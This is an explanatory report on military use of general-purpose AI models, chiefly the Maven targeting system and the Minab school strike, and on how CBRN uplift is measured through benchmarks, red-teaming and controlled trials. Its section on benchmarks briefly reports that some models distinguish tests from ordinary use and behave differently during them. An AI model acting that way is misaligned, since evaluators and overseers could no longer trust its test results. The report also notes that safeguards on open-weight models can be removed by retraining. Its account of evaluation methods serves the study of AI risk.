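# Military use and chemical and biological weapons risks of today's general-purpose AI

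## What makes a general-purpose AI system a dual-use risk?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can carry out many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software and summarising documents. Most are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which work mainly with text. Armed forces use these models in intelligence and targeting work, and the companies that build them test whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

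Military use and chemical and biological weapons risks are both described as "dual use", a term with two meanings. It can refer to technology with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as laboratory equipment that could make either a medicine or a poison. It can also refer to technology with both civilian and military uses, and the military use may be lawful. The harmful uses that worry governments most involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

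Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Their developers usually keep the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, on their own servers. Users reach the model through a website or programming interface, so the developer can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that users can then run the model unmonitored and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot recall it. Openness also lets poorer institutions build on expensive models and lets outside researchers look for flaws. The report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Restricting a frontier model may therefore delay access to a capability for only a limited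 time, unless the developers of open-weight models withhold it too.

The main distinction in military use is whether a person or the machine decides. A decision-support system gathers data and makes recommendations, but a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. As described in the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Maven Smart System, American targeting software that incorporated Claude as of March 2026, is a decision-support system. The boundary is less clear in practice. An officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations formally makes every decision, but people tend to accept automated outputs without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review whether a weapon allows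 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks broad human input into where and how the weapon is used may meet that standard.

### The same knowledge, lawful or criminal

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines them by purpose as well as by substance. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military activity that does not use toxicity as a method of warfare. The types and quantities of chemicals must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that holds far more of a chemical than its research could use does not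 meet this requirement, even if it says the chemical is for medicine.

The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, are used to direct inspection and other verification. The annex that contains them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). A newly invented poison that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if its maker intends to hurt people with it. Police may use tear gas for domestic riot control, but the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when soldiers use it as a method of warfare. The U.S. Code repeats the Convention's purpose test almost word for word.

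A toxicologist, a factory safety officer and a would-be poisoner can ask a language model the same question in the same words. A filter that blocked every scheduled chemical by name would obstruct legitimate medical and protective work, and it would miss toxic chemicals that the schedules omit. Developers therefore have to infer intent from context, which a user can make up. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also relies on context in its proposed warning signs of misuse, one of which is the acquisition or synthesis of toxic chemicals without a "legitimate context".

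### Three kinds of user

How much a model adds depends on who is using it. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, uses search engines, open literature and online forums as the baseline. The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured uplift. A model that recites a textbook may give impressive answers but no uplift. If the baseline includes last year's models, each new release may look like a small step, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small steps can add up to a large increase in risk.

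Untrained individuals do not know the science, have no laboratory, and cannot tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. They also lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The OPCW working group counts tacit knowledge among the historical barriers to the illicit synthesis of highly toxic chemicals, alongside access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. A model can explain the science and help with some of the troubleshooting, but it cannot supply a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues judged the remaining gap so wide that, outside the nuclear part of their trial, they left out people with no relevant training and instead used participants who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field.

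Trained specialists already have practical skill and often have lawful access to equipment. They tend to lack time and competence outside their own field, and a weapon requires several kinds of expertise that few people combine. A model could supply knowledge from neighbouring fields and speed up the work. Gupta and colleagues excluded this group as well, partly because experts can plan an attack unaided, so including them would inflate the measured effect. A controlled trial with experts in both groups would avoid this problem, because their existing skill would cancel out and leave only what the model added. Their other reason is better, namely that company safety policies mostly concern whether a model newly enables people who previously posed no credible threat. But this leaves open how much a malicious specialist would gain. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly enables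 novices or makes existing experts more efficient.

States have specialists, laboratories, satellites and aircraft, but they collect more imagery, intercepts and documents than their analysts have time to review. AI can sort that material quickly. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has reportedly used it to generate and rank hundreds of target recommendations in Iran. In such cases the user may be acting lawfully, and the danger is that a hurried person approves a wrong output. Armed groups fall between states and individuals. They may have money, recruits and territory, but they seldom have a state's range of experts or its secure suppliers. They can get technical help from an open-weight model, and no company can cut off that help.

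### Attempts, success and harm

A simple formula brings these differences together:

risk = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm to expect in an average year depends on how many actors might attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Untrained individuals are numerous but rarely succeed. Specialists are fewer but more likely to succeed, and a state could do the most harm with a single attack.

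To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If AI raises the chance of success 1.4-fold, this becomes 0.14 a year, or about one every seven years. If the number of attempts also triples, perhaps because the task now looks feasible to more people, it becomes 30 × 0.014 = 0.42 a year, or about one every 2.4 years. In this example, the growth in attempts, which an uplift study does not measure, adds more risk than the uplift does.

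The example is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that the 20 newcomers are as capable as the original 10, which is unlikely. If the newcomers succeed only 0.2% of the time, the total falls from 0.42 to 0.18. It also treats an attack as one task, but an attack involves several steps that must all succeed. If there are five independent steps, each with about a 40% chance of success, the overall chance is the original 1%. Improving the chance of one step 1.4-fold raises the overall chance 1.4-fold, while improving all five by that much raises it 5.4-fold. If one step is impossible, say because nobody will sell the person a necessary material, the overall chance stays at zero even with help on the other four.

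The historical record gives a rough idea of how often plots have actually succeeded. Gupta and colleagues use a database of incidents involving CBRN materials and non-state actors, and count the plots in which the perpetrators apparently intended to release an agent.

| Type of plot | Plots | Agent used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
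| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

More than half of the chemical plots ended in some use of an agent, yet only about one use in twenty caused 100 casualties. A statement about the chance of "success" therefore means little unless its author defines success. The percentages are probably too high for someone just starting to plan, because the count leaves out vague early schemes and cannot include undiscovered plots.

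The same arithmetic applies to military targeting. Total harm is the number of strikes, multiplied by the chance that a strike hits the wrong people and by the number of people harmed in each such strike. A system that halved the error rate but tripled the number of strikes would increase total harm by half.

### Kinds of evidence

No single study measures all three factors. The available types of evidence, ordered from furthest from a real event to closest, are benchmarks, expert red-teaming, controlled human trials, detected cases, official investigations and court records. Court records are the best proof that something happened, but the order depends on the question. Controlled trials are the best way to find out whether AI made a difference.

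A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks that is easy to repeat and can be used to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on a benchmark for troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This is good evidence of the model's ability to give written answers, but weak evidence of what a novice could do with them in a laboratory. Scores can also mislead because test questions sometimes leak into training data, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently during them.

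In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from a model. They can adapt to its answers, which a fixed test cannot do, and a single success proves that the capability exists. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the outcome varies with the team, its instructions and the time available. Without a comparison group, red-teaming also cannot show that the model was more helpful than a search engine.

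In a controlled trial, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants draft attack plans, some with a pre-release model and some with ordinary internet search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were which. In red-teaming, experts had rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four CBRN domains, but the trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert judgements of feasibility. Other researchers test people in a real laboratory on a harmless substitute task, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, but then have to argue that the skill would transfer. A RAND Corporation trial compared only 15 teams, using models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference. A trial that small cannot rule out a modest effect, and its results soon become outdated.

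Companies and security researchers publish accounts of misuse they detect. These accounts show that somebody tried to misuse AI, but they don't provide a reliable count of attempts, because companies choose which cases to disclose and nobody sees what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. It is also hard to tell from these accounts whether the person would have managed just as well without AI.

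Official investigators can often obtain evidence that outsiders cannot, including seized devices, chat logs, military records and witness accounts. Their findings are therefore stronger on what happened, but much may stay classified, and an armed force that investigates its own strike has an interest in the outcome. Court records add sworn evidence that an opposing side can challenge, but they address narrow questions. A ruling on whether a government treated a supplier lawfully does not settle whether the supplier's model chose targets well, and an indictment remains an allegation until the prosecution proves it.

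Much of the public information about military AI comes from journalists who cite unnamed officials, which is weaker evidence than an official finding. These accounts may well be accurate, and several independent ones carry more weight than one, but only a named official, a released document or a court can confirm them.

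## How do armed forces use general-purpose AI today?

Most people who use general-purpose AI in the American military use it for office work. More than 1.3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal for commercial chatbots, within five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026 from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and strike targets, reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. It still gets most of the attention, because its users choose what to bomb and because it has been used with a general-purpose model in a war.

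### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to run image-recognition software over drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the present system. Much of what follows comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The explainer draws on unpublished Palantir documentation and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

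The process starts with data. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The data includes drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written documents. According to the Brennan Center, it also includes social media and information bought from commercial data brokers.

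The next step is data fusion. Sensors record in incompatible formats, and analysts used to move between terminals, sometimes carrying printouts. Maven puts the data on one map, which also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from finding a target to striking it had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Data fusion doesn't require a language model. It also doesn't correct a wrong entry in an old database, which appears on the map beside live video and looks just as current.

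Object-recognition models then search the images. These models are older and much more limited than language models, and developers train them for narrow tasks such as spotting vehicles. When a model finds a possible target in a satellite or drone feed, a yellow box appears around it on screen, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring the language model Claude onto classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the rest of its software. Users could then ask the system questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image software, and that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work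 out possible responses. Other tools in the platform analyse uploaded documents or help staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

Sources disagree about how much Claude mattered to targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate all language models, and Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, on whom the article relies, says Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped to coordinate the other components. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives Claude a larger role, saying that commanders could use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. Both accounts could be right if Claude turned the commander's request into queries and other software supplied the candidate targets. Even then,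 a model that reduces thousands of detections to a short answer affects which of them the commander looks at.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the operator selects a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach. The operator compares time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, and orders the strike from the same screen. *The Guardian* reported that the system also recommends specific weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

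Targeting involves many people besides the operator at the screen. Defense One describes a process in which a commander asks for options and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for individual units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. This rule presumably applies only to this process, since the Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons.

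After a strike, drones and satellites look at the site again, and the operator follows the result on the same screen. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Assessing the damage is the last step in what soldiers call the kill chain (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Faster software doesn't solve the problem that an image can show that a building has collapsed but is much worse evidence of who was inside or whether the building was a military one.

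### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. The evidence that they used Claude in the raid comes mainly from unnamed sources. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 13 February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters, which relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), could not immediately verify it. The Pentagon, the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to its questions. Two people with direct knowledge also told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid, according to IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation*.

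Anthropic said that it "cannot comment" on any specific operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to acknowledging that the military had used Claude in the raid. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes a meeting at which he brought up the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about that use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had done so. The complaint makes little sense unless the military did use Claude. However, this is a press account of a private meeting, and the dispute was over what Anthropic had asked Palantir.

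Claude's role in the Maduro raid is unknown. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) relays a report that AI-enabled targeting helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas, but does not establish that the AI was Claude. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Euronews that he believes the model did "more mundane tasks" such as collecting or analysing satellite images (Desmarais, *AI on the battlefield*). CSIS says only that the military reached Claude through an unspecified Palantir system, which may not have been Maven. The reports are decent evidence that a frontier model was used in a classified operation, but almost no evidence of whether it was useful.

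### The strikes on Iran

The evidence from Iran is better because named officials have spoken about the use of AI there. The American campaign began on 28 February 2026, hours after the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic's products in government, with six months to phase them out. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. The next day Stanley described to a Palantir conference how Maven gathered intelligence and proposed courses of action. Neither man mentions Claude in the remarks Klare quotes.

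Stanley went further a few days later, saying it would take more than a month to begin switching from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The wording is Bloomberg's, but Stanley is named and was responsible for the software, so it is reasonable to treat the use of Anthropic's products in the campaign as officially acknowledged, though not any particular task they performed.

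Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, produced the hundreds of ranked target recommendations and gave precise coordinates. The *Post* also reported that commanders depended so heavily on the system that the government would use its legal powers to keep it if Amodei tried to withdraw it. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, recounts that CBS News had its own sources for Claude's use after the ban. The agreement between outlets makes the basic claim that the military used Claude credible, but it lends less support to the details, some of which come from a single newspaper.

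The best-known figure is that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, so the first day's total was about three times the average. A busy first day would be expected if intelligence staff had been preparing target lists long before the war. Hitting 1,000 targets also takes many aircraft and missiles, however quickly a computer can list the targets. These accounts don't make clear how many of the targets Maven newly identified and how many it merely organised.

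The speed of the campaign reveals little about how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff could have vetted many of the targets weeks earlier. To judge how careful the checks were, one would need to know how many reviewers there were, when they did the work and how often they rejected a target. Those missing facts also matter for understanding the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which the next section examines.

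### Who supplies the models now

The Pentagon's main arrangements with frontier AI companies date from July 2025, when it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained for *The Intercept* through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Because these are released documents, they are better evidence of what the military wanted than any press report about Caracas, although they are heavily redacted.

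In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed all four companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from certain contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

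On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other suppliers for its classified networks. They include companies not known for building language models, such as Nvidia, which makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which run data centres. The military sorts networks by "impact level", according to how sensitive their data is.

| Network or system | Data | Suppliers | Position in late 2026 |
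|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (Impact Level 5) | Sensitive but unclassified | Google, OpenAI, xAI | Gemini available since December 2025, ChatGPT and Grok since 31 August 2026 |
| Impact Level 6 | Secret | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Agreements announced 1 May 2026 |
| Impact Level 7 | Most highly classified | The same eight | Agreements announced 1 May 2026 |
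| Maven Smart System | Classified | OpenAI and xAI, according to a Pentagon official | Claude removed |

The Pentagon's agreements with the eight companies do not show that all of their models are already in use. When the Pentagon named the companies, some were still finalising their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the announcements gave neither prices nor start dates. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public. More is known about the unclassified portal, where the military's version of ChatGPT will support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

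The Pentagon took longer to move away from Claude than the ban suggested. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than either. He was a party to the dispute and offered no test results, so his remarks are better evidence of which models Maven now uses than of which is best. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools in early October. The National Security Agency may have been at least one exception, as Breaking Defense noted in May that it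 was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

The terms of the new agreements remain mostly secret. The Pentagon has said they cover "lawful operational use", which leaves the limits to existing law. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so the phrase does very little to restrict them. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any differences between them, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms it refused to Anthropic.

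*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), published in *The Intercept*, describes a released version of an amended OpenAI contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the Pentagon took it out. *The Intercept* had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to it is unresolved.

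### Other armed forces

There is much less public evidence about other countries, and a good deal of it concerns software other than general-purpose AI. Israel is the best-documented case. Media investigations recounted by the Brennan Center found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under great pressure to approve them quickly. Those recommendations came from the military's own targeting software, not from a chatbot. There is also evidence that Israel uses general-purpose models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe, translate and otherwise process intercepted communications.

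Russia and Ukraine both fly drones with some autonomy in their war, according to *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026). To keep working when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, these drones need small programs that navigate or follow an object, not a large language model. The Brennan Center lists Ukraine, along with Iraq, Syria and Yemen, among the countries where Maven has been used, but it does not specify who operated it there or whether a language model was involved. CSIS reports that NATO allies also use Maven. That makes Palantir's software a likely route for general-purpose models to reach other Western forces, though the allied versions may differ from the American one.

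Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. This was research, far from use in the field, and the report did not show that Chinese units had adopted the adapted model. Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Euronews that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way, which is too strong given the Reuters report. On Russia, Verdi gave only the opinion that its AI is less sophisticated than China's. Both armed forces are secretive, and neither has to answer American freedom-of-information requests, so the smaller public record of their AI use does not show that they use it less than the United States does.

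### The case for the tools

Supporters first argue that there is more data than analysts can review. Some drone video from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was never reviewed. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of the firm's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says that before his colleagues had AI tools, they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. He is not a neutral source, and his percentages sound like a rough guess, but nobody seriously disputes that there is a backlog or that software is good at sorting one.

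The evidence for speed is more striking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Some of the reduction in staff must come from two decades of ordinary progress in computers and networks, and an exercise spares its participants much of the confusion of war. The exercises were largely over when Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, so the results do not show what Claude added. An unnamed official in Manson's book did estimate the effect of language models, saying they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

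Angelo also quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University and criticizes these systems. Jones thinks the attack on Iran would have been impossible, or nearly so, at that speed and volume without AI. The tools probably did make the campaign faster, since both a critic and the Pentagon say so. But the speed did not necessarily help to win anything. Joshi sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no mechanism connecting the destruction of so many targets to the aims of the war.

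A more modest claim is that AI speeds up office work, and the evidence for it is also mixed. The Pentagon claims that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent said he could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account as in four hours on government systems, because the portal would not let him connect other software or build agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Yet the Pentagon says in a press release that the portal has hundreds of thousands of agents. Perhaps access varies between users, or the Pentagon counts very simple programs as agents.

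The claim about precision has the weakest support. In principle, a commander who can see civilians, friendly troops and no-strike sites on one map should make fewer mistakes, and a better match between weapon and target should reduce the damage around it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover speed and staffing. The little public information about accuracy is discouraging. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's software reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow in 2024. Those results are two years old and concern the object-recognition models, whose errors analysts are supposed to catch. To show that the whole system is more precise, the Pentagon would have to publish how often strikes hit the wrong people when planned with Maven and when planned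 without it.

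## Has AI-assisted targeting harmed civilians?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. Early reports put the death toll above 170. A United Nations fact-finding mission and a preliminary American military inquiry both concluded that the United States carried out the strike. American forces were using AI-assisted targeting software in the campaign, but that does not establish that the software contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon investigated whether it did, but had not released its findings by mid-September.

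### Who carried out the strike

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's treatment of protesters, and the mission's latest report also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building itself, which rules out a stray missile. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and another soon hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

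Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The investigative group Bellingcat also worked out the location of a video that shows a Tomahawk diving towards the base.

The death toll is less certain. The mission reported at least 156 deaths. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures, including one reported by CNN of 168 children and 14 adults.

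President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March unnamed officials were telling reporters that the preliminary inquiry pointed to American forces. Admiral Brad Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and Trump said in June that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Neither remark is a formal admission.

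Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN (via KEYT) that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. He still had not released it when the Associated Press published *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* on 17 September 2026.

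The UN mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. It relied on interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. These sources are good evidence of what hit the school and what the building looked like from above, but much weaker evidence of what American officers knew or what their software displayed.

### How the school became a target

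The school building had once been part of the naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the strike, the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had a website.

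The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's records of foreign military sites, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. According to The New York Times (2026), when the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. The newspaper also reports that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which may explain why nobody had updated the record.

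The military may also have missed a note saying the site was a school, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation relayed by The Decoder. If so, somebody in the American government knew the building was a school, but the information never reached the people who approved the strike. The Decoder also describes flaws in the DIA's databases and a delayed move to a newer one.

Cooper offered a partial defence, calling the investigation "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. But the satellite evidence shows the school in a separate compound beside the base, not on it. The school was not a lawful target, although the base was.

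### The duty to verify a target

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between military objectives and civilian objects. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian casualties. Article 52 requires them to presume that a place such as a school is civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but states widely regard the duty of precaution as customary law, which binds the United States as well.

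What is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available. A soldier under fire cannot check as much as a planner who has weeks to prepare a strike. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile a record that was years out of date with this standard, given that the school was visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion in March, and the UN mission did so in September.

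AI arguably makes the duty more demanding, because a military that can search images from many sources in seconds can hardly argue that checking a fixed building again was infeasible.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike was a crime. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Just Security had argued in March that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who aimed at the building because he believed it was a barracks would have neither. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission's case rests instead on recklessness in verification, though he thinks the mission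 could have argued it more convincingly. Lawyers therefore disagree partly about whether recklessness is enough and partly about facts that only the Pentagon has.

### What would show that AI caused the mistake

Investigators examined whether AI models, "data crunching programs" or other technical means were to blame, officials told The New York Times. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

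Early accounts from unnamed sources mostly blamed people. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. These accounts are from March, before the investigators had submitted their findings, and some of the sources may have wanted to protect a system the military depends on. The accounts also don't rule out a role for AI, because software can pass on a wrong label that a person entered.

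Central Command used Maven throughout the campaign, so the system probably handled the Minab target at some stage. Showing that it caused the strike would require knowing what would have happened without it. If officers put the building on a list by hand and Maven only showed it on a map, they would probably have struck it anyway. If Maven ranked the building so highly that it joined the first day's targets without a closer look, the software was a partial cause, even though a person had labelled the building. The case against the software would be strongest if the software itself had misidentified the building, or if a language model had summarised the file and left out the note about the school.

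The Pentagon could settle most of this with records that it presumably holds.

| Evidence | What it would establish | Public position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Whether staff used Maven or a language model on this target, and when | The Pentagon had not released them |
| The recommendation | Whether software nominated or ranked the building, and how confidently | The Pentagon had not released it |
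| The data behind it | Whether the wrong label was older than the software | Partly known: press accounts trace the label to the DIA |
| The human review | Who checked the target, for how long and with which images | Partly known: press accounts describe a missing check, but not the reviewers or their timing |

The public evidence is strongest on the data and weakest on the software. An ordinary database error is the most plausible explanation for how the mistake began, but there is little public evidence about why nobody caught it.

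### Old data in a faster system

A targeting system that uses an old database also picks up its mistakes. Just Security suggests that if Maven used the DIA's labels without checking them, it may have given an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence".

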